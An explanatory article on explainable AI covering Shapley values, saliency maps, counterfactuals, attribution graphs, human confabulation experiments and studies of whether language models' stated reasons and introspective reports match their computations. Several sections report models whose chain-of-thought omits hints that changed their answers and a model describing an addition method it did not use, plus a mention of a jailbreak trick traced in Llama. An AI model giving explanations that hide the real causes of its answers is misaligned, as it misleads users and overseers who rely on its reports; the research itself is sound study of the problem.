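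Suppose another lender approves only applicants who have both a job and a guarantor. Let x₁ be 1 if the applicant has a job and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if the applicant has a guarantor and 0 if not. The output is f = x₁ × x₂, where 1 means approval. An applicant with both gets the loan and asks how much each fact contributed.

*Shapley values* answer such questions with a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on them. The calculation starts from a *baseline*, a reference case that stands for the absence of information. It then switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes. For feature i,

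φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where M is the number of features and the sum covers every set S of the other features. f(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's.

If the baseline is someone with neither a job nor a guarantor, (0, 0), switching the job first adds nothing, and switching the guarantor then raises the output from 0 to 1. In the reverse order, the job gets the whole increase, so each averages 0.5. If the baseline is instead someone with a job but no guarantor, (1, 0), switching the job changes nothing in either order, because both people have a job, and switching the guarantor always adds 1. The values are then 0 for the job and 1 for the guarantor.

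A single decision can have two correct explanations even when the rule behind it is completely transparent. If a loan requires both a job and a second qualification, and an applicant with both gets it, one explanation accounts for why she got the loan when a person with neither wouldn't. The other accounts for why she got it when a person with only a job wouldn't.

SHAP usually averages over the people in a dataset instead of choosing one reference person. If 90 per cent of applicants have a job and 10 per cent have a guarantor, independently of each other, the job gets a credit of 0.055 and the guarantor 0.855. If those shares were reversed, the job would get most of the credit, even though the rule and the applicant were the same.

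Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three reasonable conditions. The values must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, and an absent feature must get a value of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its value must not fall. This theorem is often a reason to prefer SHAP, but it applies only after someone has decided what "absent" means, and the example shows how much depends on that decision.

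Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since 30 features have over a billion combinations. The software therefore works from a sample, and commonly treats the features as independent. It may then run the model on people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

For images, a popular alternative is a *saliency map*, which colours each pixel by its influence on the answer. The simplest kind calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, the same calculation that attackers use to make adversarial images. A variant called Integrated Gradients adds up these effects along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image.

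A saliency map that neatly outlines the dog in a photograph can look convincing even if the outline comes from the photograph alone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduced two tests for this. The first replaces the network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the network learned. The second test compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels.

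According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods known for attractive maps, do not depend on the network's weights or training data. This is likely because their maps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, and the edges in a picture are the same whatever the weights are.

Later work made the verdict less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that Integrated Gradients passes when the comparison includes whether each pixel counted for or against the label, and fails when it doesn't. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the model. Passing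 doesn't prove that the method's map is correct either, because a map could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Maps can also differ between networks that do the same job equally well. *Signal or noise?* compared networks trained from different random starting points on the same data and for the same task, classifying electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity). All were accurate, but the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognising a normal rhythm, where only a few parts of the trace should matter.

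Each map may still be right about its own network, since the networks may have learned different cues, just as the two banks' networks relied on different facts. But any one of the maps would mislead a doctor who hoped to learn something about hearts. The maps are also vague. If one highlights the T-wave, a late bump in each heartbeat, the reason could be its height, its shape or its timing.

### What would have changed the answer

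A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have produced a different answer. The refused applicant would have got her loan if her repayments had taken slightly less than 40 per cent of her income, if she had been in her job for just under nine years, or if she had missed no payments. Software finds such explanations by searching for the smallest change that crosses the threshold. She can check each one by having the bank rerun the network with the changed input, which makes this the most dependable kind of explanation so far.

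Explaining a loan decision by the smallest change that would reverse it also depends on a judgment, because someone has to decide how many months of work equal a percentage point of debt. Some changes are useless as advice, since a borrower can't undo a missed payment.

A change that alters the prediction may also leave the real outcome unchanged. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour could change a model's diagnosis, but it wouldn't cure the condition. Similarly, a loan applicant who moved her debts into a relative's name might get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

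Haufe and colleagues identify a problem with LIME, Shapley values, gradients and counterfactuals. Suppose that healthy blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and that a disease raises it by 20 points. A reading of 140 then indicates disease in a 40-year-old, whose healthy value would be 120, but is normal for an 80-year-old. The best model subtracts the effect of age from the reading, so all four methods report that age matters, even though the disease is equally common at every age.

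Scores that mark age as important are right in one sense, because changing the age while keeping the same reading changes the diagnosis. But a doctor who reads that age was important is likely to conclude, wrongly, that the disease is related to age. A model that used race only to remove an irrelevant difference from some other measurement would look suspicious in the same way. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret such scores without knowing how the data came about, and that this is just as true of a simple weighted sum.

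They also report that different methods often give inconsistent explanations of the same decision. A company that has to justify a refusal could therefore run several methods and publish the explanation that suits it best.

### A proof that credit scores can be uninformative

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if the credits it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own.

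Suppose two lenders score people only on their savings. Both give 0.4 to someone with no savings and 0.7 to someone with £10,000. If the baseline is no savings, completeness requires savings to get a credit of 0.3 in both cases. But one lender's score keeps rising with savings, while the other's peaks at £8,000 and is falling at £10,000. A customer with £10,000 who learns that her savings contributed +0.3 can't tell whether saving more would raise or lower her score.

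The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any credit a feature could receive, and any way the output could respond to small changes in that feature, some model has exactly that credit and response. Bilodeau and colleagues construct such a model by fixing its behaviour near the case being explained and changing it elsewhere until the feature receives the chosen credit.

So no rule for deciding from the credits whether the output rises or falls with a feature is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The accuracy a rule guarantees for all models whose output rises and the accuracy it guarantees for all models whose output falls add up to at most 100 per cent. Tossing a coin reaches the same total, because it is right half the time in both cases.

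The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary over some range around the case and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the case and to be piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the second assumption. Linear models don't, and their credits do reveal how the output responds to the feature.

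The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on the networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. They varied each feature by up to a tenth of its range to measure the network's response, then tested whether the feature's attribution score predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images. The image result is less damaging because the researchers counted each pixel as a separate feature, and people usually want to know about whole regions.

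Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding on the question first, then running the model many times to answer it. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an X-ray classifier is sensitive to a watermark covering ten pixels. If the hospital knows a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this won't work for every question. But the theorem only rules out reading the answer from an all-purpose list of credits, and Bilodeau and colleagues write that the goals of interpretability "are not impossible to achieve".

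### Tracing a decision through the network

The methods so far connect inputs to outputs and leave out what happens in between. Early attempts to look inside concentrated on single units. Yosinski found one that responded to faces, and he used a program that adjusts a picture until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. For units in AlexNet, the program produced ghostly but recognisable caricatures of the right objects, though only when he restricted it to pictures with the statistics of natural images. Without that restriction, it produced what looked like television static. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected, "You could have many explanations for what a complex model is doing", and asked whether researchers simply pick the one they want.

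*Circuit tracing*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, follows one answer of a language model through many internal steps. Single units usually take part in several patterns, so researchers first train a *replacement model* that imitates the original but represents its internal activity with a much larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. This makes each feature more likely to stand for one thing.

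The researchers run a prompt through the replacement model and draw an *attribution graph*, whose points are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible answers. Arrows connect each point to the later ones it affects. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) sets out, the weight of an arrow from s to t is

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is how active the source is and w is its effective influence on the target for this prompt.

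Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph might have an arrow from the word "Dallas" to a feature that is active in texts about Texas, and another from that feature to "Austin". If the Texas feature has an activity of 2 and an influence of 0.6 on the answer, the second arrow's weight is their product, 1.2. The graph looks much more like a reason than a list of weights does, because it includes an intermediate step that a person can name. Researchers can test this step by suppressing the Texas feature in the original model, which should make "Austin" less likely.

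Labelling the features is the laborious part, because a person has to read examples of text that activate each one and guess what they have in common. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. It measures which inputs affect each feature and which outputs the feature affects, and groups features with similar roles. A language model then describes each group, and the system scores the descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also replaces manual labelling with language models.

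ADAG recovered circuits that made sense on tasks people had already analysed by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, it also found groups of features responsible for a trick that gets the model to give harmful advice, and the researchers could use those groups to steer the model's behaviour. This is stronger evidence than any plausible label, because they changed a suspected cause and saw the behaviour change.

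As *WASD* (2026) notes, the replacement model only approximates the original, so a graph that describes the replacement correctly can still be wrong about the model that gave the answer. Each graph also covers only one prompt. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Rudin's objection also still applies. A replacement model with different features could divide the same computation into different steps, and both graphs might look sensible. Experiments that suppress features can rule out some graphs, but more than one may remain.

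### Whether explanation is impossible in principle

The computer scientist Walid Saba thinks that attempts to explain the decisions of purely neural systems can't succeed. In *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes explanation as inference in reverse, starting from the output and accounting for every step in terms of the original inputs. A symbolic program can do this because it keeps a structured record of the computation, but he argues that a network has no such structure.

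His second article, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* in Communications of the ACM, gives an example. Asked for 3 × (5 + 2), a symbolic program adds 5 and 2 to get 7, multiplies by 3 to get 21, and can report both steps. A neural network outputs 21 because the question resembles the many sums it was trained on. The network breaks the inputs into tiny, meaningless features, and nobody can recover the inputs from the result.

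The loan network illustrates his point. Unit A passes on 1.2 for the refused applicant, and it would pass on the same value for someone who spends 60 per cent of her income on debts, has missed no payments and started her job today. Nobody could work out from 1.2 alone which applicant produced it.

But the loss of information is not the real obstacle. The number 21 doesn't show how it was calculated either, since it is also 20 + 1. The symbolic program can explain its result because it recorded its steps, and a computer can just as easily record every step of a network. Researchers also have the original inputs, and can change one and run the network again.

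Saba's stronger argument is that the recorded steps mean nothing to a person. Attribution graphs are the best reply, because they contain intermediate steps that researchers have named and, in some cases, confirmed by experiment. Saba could answer that people added those names afterwards, to an approximation of the network. That is a fair description of present practice, but it supports only the weaker claim that explaining a network takes experimental work and often yields only part of the answer, whereas a symbolic program's record comes with the calculation.

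Saba also holds that a system must understand a process to explain it or to handle truly new cases. He concluded from this that networks would never be able to plan, but current models can. Either they have some of the understanding he denied them, or a system can handle new problems without it. In both cases, a system's success at a task is weak evidence about whether anyone can explain how it succeeded.

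A complete symbolic record doesn't guarantee an explanation either. A program with a million interlocking rules could list every rule it applied to a loan application, in plain English and in the right order. If the list ran to thousands of pages, the decision would still be inscrutable in Selbst and Barocas's sense. The applicant would need someone to tell her which rules made her result differ from other applicants' results, and which applicants she was being compared with.

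## Whether people and language models can say why they decided

A bank that can't trace a network's steps might instead ask for reasons, as it would ask a loan officer. The small loan network can't reply, but a language model will answer in fluent English, as the officer would. The reasons they give are often wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected cases of *confabulation*, in which people sincerely give false reasons for what they did. Researchers have found since 2023 that language models also give reasons that don't match the causes of their answers. Claim 3 is therefore roughly right about what people and models say about themselves, although training can make a model's reports much more accurate on narrow questions.

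### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known case is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares from Nisbett and Wilson's later account: 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left, 17 and 31 per cent chose the next two, and 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one survey in seventy.

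Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons. When they asked directly whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

The psychologists couldn't fully explain the choices either. They had found the effect by accident while testing whether the smell of clothes mattered, and they guessed that shoppers hold off choosing until they have seen everything. Nakajima and colleagues found a similar preference for the right among diners taking chopsticks and shoppers in Japanese supermarkets, but an earlier study of Californian supermarkets had found a preference for the middle. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* reports a retest of the original claim, with mixed results according to Nakajima and colleagues. The cause may be the hand people reach with, so "because it was on the right" may be only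 part of the true reason. In a mock shop, people whom the experimenters had steered into using their right hand took 62 per cent of items from the right-hand end of a row of four, while people using their left hand took 63 per cent from the left-hand end.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their judgements. When asked for a reason, people use a common theory about what usually leads to such a choice and name whatever seems plausible. For example, they might say they preferred a pair of stockings for its better quality, but not for its position on the right, which doesn't seem a plausible reason. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would be right when the true cause is both noticeable and plausible. Even then, they argued, people are right only because the common theory happens to fit.

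The best evidence for this is that outsiders give the same explanations as the people involved. Nisbett and Wilson asked 152 students to read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who were shown the description only after reading the extract predicted almost exactly the same effect. Reading the full version therefore seems to have taught students nothing about what had moved them.

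People can even reverse cause and effect when they explain their judgments. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms much more, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, and that disliking him had not affected how they rated his accent.

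### What the critics of the stockings study got right

Another of these experiments shows why the results are harder to interpret than they seem. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which were meant to make them think of Tide when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

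Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that experiments of this kind expect people to report something they cannot observe. The effect is a difference between two groups, and each student belonged to only one. The results support the objection, since about 10 of every 20 students who said "Tide" after memorising the pair would have said it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" could therefore have been the true reason for half of them. The auditor of the biased bank had the same difficulty, and could count the unfair refusals but not say which applicants had suffered them. Smith and Miller thought psychologists should ask when people have access to their reasons, rather than whether they ever do.

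*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (Adair and Spinner, 1981) argued that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have given the answers the situation seemed to call for. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that a shopper might deny the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a student might assume an experimenter who asks about a passage expects it to have had an effect. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results don't show how often people are wrong in daily life. But their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

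In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people solving a problem can accurately say aloud whatever is passing through their short-term memory, as long as nobody asks them to explain it. They distrusted explanations given afterwards as much as Nisbett and Wilson did. Their argument therefore supports trusting what someone says while doing a puzzle more than it supports trusting a loan officer's explanation of last week's refusal.

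Thinking aloud may change the decision a person is describing, even if the description is honest. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) compared thinking aloud with working in silence, using 24 students and four tasks. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between two gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. Ericsson and Simon's theory could account for the effect on addition, which puts a heavy load on memory, but not for the effect on the gambles. When students instead reported their thinking after finishing a problem, they forgot or invented a substantial amount in all four tasks.

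*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, raises the newest objection. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and introspection with reasoning about the past. A shopper may know that she compared four pairs and that one seemed softer, without knowing what made it seem softer. This is a fair defence of introspection, but on this account people may still not know what caused their judgements. Someone who asks why a bank refused her wants to know the cause, and the officer's accurate memory of having felt doubtful about her file doesn't supply it.

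### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In the stockings study, the experimenters had to infer the true cause from group averages. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this in a 2005 study. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead.

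Participants noticed 13 per cent of the switches at the time. The figure rises to at most 26 per cent if it includes everyone who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. In the other cases, participants explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Some cited details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

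Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no experimental programme had followed up Nisbett and Wilson's famous article. They compared the explanations people gave for their real choices with those they gave when the option they chose had been switched for another, and found very few differences. If people explain a choice they never made in much the same way as a real one, then fluency, detail and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is true.

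Later experiments extended the result beyond faces. In 2010, the same group found that shoppers noticed no more than a third of switches between jams or teas they had just tasted or smelled. In 2012, the group secretly reversed the meaning of some answers on a questionnaire about moral issues, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversed statements. Many of them then argued for the opposite of the view they had marked.

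Choice blindness shows that people can produce a convincing reason without any access to the real one, and often can't tell the two apart. It doesn't show that their ordinary explanations are false. Someone who picked a face for its smile may correctly give that reason when the faces aren't switched.

### Testing a model's stated reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It resembles Ericsson and Simon's thinking aloud, and it would be very useful if it were *faithful*, meaning that it described what caused the answer.

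To test whether a model's explanation includes what caused its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with "Hint: A" added at the end. If the model answers C without the hint and A with it, the hint probably caused the change, though researchers have to repeat both versions because a model's answers can vary from run to run. They then check whether the explanation for the second answer mentions the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers and the model mentions it in 10 of those cases, the explanations are faithful, by this measure, a quarter of the time.

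Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a version of this test in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. They justified their wrong answers with arguments about the content of the question. The researchers read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the pattern in the examples.

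Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These models mentioned such hints more often than the earlier ones had, but still usually left them out.

An explanation can leave out a cause without inventing a false one. A model might be influenced by the hinted answer as it works through the question, and report only the working. Its explanation would be incomplete, much like the explanation of a student who checked the answer at the back of the book first. But a customer who relied on it would still be misled about what to change.

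Models also fail when researchers ask about the hint directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, how its answer would change if they removed the hint. They chose questions for which it would change about half the time, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases. It correctly predicted its answer without the hint 96 per cent of the time when that answer was the same, but only 10 per cent of the time when it was different. The model seems to have answered as if hints didn't affect it, just as the shoppers assumed that position didn't affect them.

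The missing information is often present inside the model. In a study described in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe applied before the model had written a word predicted whether the model would use the hint, and it was as accurate as a second language model that had read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate still. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate each layer's activity into words as the model writes, and train a classifier on the translations to find where the written reasoning differs from the computation.

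### How Claude added 36 and 59

Planting a cue can reveal that a model's explanation omits something, but not how the model reached its answer. In one case from 2025, researchers could compare the explanation with the computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 when it answered immediately, without written steps.

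The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum as roughly 36 plus 60 and produced something near 92. The other used only the last digits, relying on what was in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but together they determine the answer. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only whole number in that range that ends in 5.

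When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The part about 6 and 9 was close to the truth, but the graph showed that the model had not followed the rest of this procedure.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and separately learned to add by whatever internal method predicted the right digits. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, except that the model's explanations come from human writing rather than common theories. However, the graph describes an approximation of the model, and the finding concerns a sum done in one step. If a model writes down "carry the 1" before it answers, it can use that line to work out the answer, and the description may then be true.

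### Asking a model what is on its mind

A model that gives a false explanation of how it did one sum may still have some access to its own workings. To test for such access, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model when it gives its report, and the surest way to know is to cause it themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) takes this approach.

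To insert the concept "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity on the same prompt with other words in place of "dust". This left a list of numbers that represents dust. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its processing, added those numbers to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. To count as a success, the model's answer had to report a detected thought before using the word, and then identify the concept correctly. If the word came first, the model could have based its report on what it had already written.

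Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with 50 concepts and the best settings. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. The same injections didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. In some of the failures, the model denied noticing anything, but the concept still appeared in its answer. For example, with "ocean" injected, it reported no unusual thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

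In a second experiment, Lindsey put a word the model hadn't chosen, such as "bread", into its reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as its own. This looks like choice blindness, since the model claimed a choice it hadn't made. But the result also suggests that the model's answer drew on its earlier activity, which Lindsey had altered.

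Lindsey describes this ability as highly unreliable and warns that only the detection and the name of the concept are verified. The model may have made up other details, such as its claim that a thought felt "overly intense".

### The sceptical tests of 2026

Several groups then asked what such a success means. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on open models. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but some evidence of introspection survived their controls. The models could sometimes tell that something had happened, but not which concept had been injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts a related worry from a researcher named Godet, who found that an injection can push a model towards "yes" on questions it would normally answer "no". But Godet also found that a model could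 detect injections more often than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) offer the simpler explanation that the model detects something odd without identifying its own activity as the source. They added trials in which the model's activity was left alone but the prompt contained a line like "You are obsessed with dust". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injected trials from ordinary ones, as Claude had, but they often labelled the obsessive prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

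Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels just as well, so the models could have done so without using information about that activity. The researchers conclude that introspection remains unproven, but they don't claim that models are incapable of it.

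A larger test came out negative. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed, in more than 78,000 measurements. The probability that a model's report would rank a randomly chosen altered run above an unaltered one was 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5.

The models' internal activity contained the information they needed to report the alteration. A probe reading that activity detected the alteration 96 per cent of the time in one model and 75 per cent in another. In a test, a model trained specially for the task correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. One model without this training always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but was less confident in that answer when something had. Ferrara concludes that the fault is in the path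 from internal activity to words.

These results are compatible with Lindsey's, because a weak ability may appear only in some large models. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while Lindsey's best results came from Anthropic's most capable models at the time, at the layer and strength that worked best. All of these models are older than the best models of late 2026.

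Reports about a model's general state seem even less reliable. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit a form that the system always rejected, and to rate their own distress from 1 to 7 at every step. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing "processing strain" but did nothing. After using it, they rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average, though the task was still impossible. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. The ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going, though Szeider points out that they might accurately track some internal state that the description had changed, as a placebo can change how much pain a patient feels.

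### Training a model to describe itself

Ferrara's specially trained model suggests that training can build the missing path. Li and colleagues tried this with more useful questions. They ran Qwen3-8B on thousands of questions with and without a hint, then trained a copy of it to predict the results. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same predictions about Qwen. In a second task, they replaced part of Qwen's internal activity with activity from another prompt, and the trained models had to predict how Qwen's output would change.

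| Model making the prediction about Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83% correct | 64% correct |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58% correct | 54% correct |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 9% correct | 5% correct |

Both models received the same training, so Qwen's lead suggests that a model has some advantage in describing itself. The trained copy may do well because it processes the question much as the original does and can in effect rerun the decision, which wouldn't require introspection in any rich sense.

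Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a model that explains its own behaviour has merely memorised facts about its former self. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how it had behaved at the start, while also training it to keep behaving in roughly the same way. Its behaviour still drifted a little, and the training included no explanations of the new behaviour. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements about people's stories, and 63 per cent for decisions to refuse a request.

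Guo and colleagues also replaced pieces of the model's internal activity and measured the effect on its answer and on its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the pressure to keep its behaviour stable. The second model's explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. So training on explanations can produce self-descriptions that are either current or out of date, depending on how it is done.

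### Telling a true report from a lucky one

Nisbett and Wilson argued that even people's correct reports come from plausible theories. This is very hard to test in people, because a correct report sounds the same whatever its source. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside a model for a difference between reports from different sources.

Qwen3-32B was trained to choose on behalf of 100 invented customers, each with random preferences over five product features. For example, a customer choosing a washing machine might give noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −40. With each feature on a scale from 0 to 1, a quiet but expensive machine with noise at 0.2 and price at 0.9 scores −20 − 36 = −56 on these two features. A loud, cheap one at 0.7 and 0.3 scores −70 − 12 = −82, so the customer chooses the quiet one if the machines are otherwise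 equal. The training data included the customers' choices but not their weights, which could not be guessed from common sense because they were random.

Atkinson and colleagues then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it had weighed each feature. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to describe its preferences accurately without being trained to do so, but long after it had learned to act on them.

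The researchers used the early and late versions to build 32 matched pairs of models, each with one model that gave accurate reports and one that didn't. For each model, they measured how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The cosine similarity between the two sets of measurements averaged 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. In the models with accurate reports, the most important parts for both tasks were in layer 38 of 64. In the others, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. Those models apparently stored what drove their choices too late in the network for the reporting process to use it.

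This difference can be seen without reading the report. For now, it distinguishes groups but not individual models, because the two groups' scores overlap. Some accurate models had low scores, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer through a process unconnected with the choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought that all accurate human reports were produced this way.

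### Why a model's reasons are easier to check

So both people and language models can give a plausible reason that played no part in their decision, often drawn from what people usually say about such decisions. Investigators have different options for dealing with this problem in people and in models.

Researchers can test whether a hint changed a language model's answer by asking the same question with and without the hint, as many times as necessary, with no memory of earlier attempts carried over. This can show that one particular answer depended on the hint, whatever explanation the model gives. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't test individual students this way, because a student who has memorised "ocean" and "moon" can't unlearn them. They compared two groups instead, which showed how often the words prompted students to name the detergent Tide, but not which students had been influenced.

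Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and know exactly what they changed. Psychologists can usually change only what a person sees and hears, so Johansson and colleagues could swap the photograph but not directly change the preference. Probes can also recover information that a model fails to report, as they did with Ferrara's alterations, but brain scans can't do the same for a loan officer's reasons.

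These advantages depend on access to the model. Anyone who can query it can test it with hints, but altering or inspecting its internal activity requires the weights. Singh and colleagues had to use open models because nobody outside Anthropic could repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude. A customer who sees only the final explanation has no better grounds for believing a model than for believing a loan officer.

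## Whether accurate prediction costs interpretability

A bank that can't rely on its system's explanations could instead use an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. Claim 4, that the most accurate systems are also the hardest to explain, implies that such a model would predict less accurately. The loss of accuracy is usually small and sometimes zero for tables of records, such as loan files, but it is still large for images and text.

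### Two ideas of what a statistical model is for

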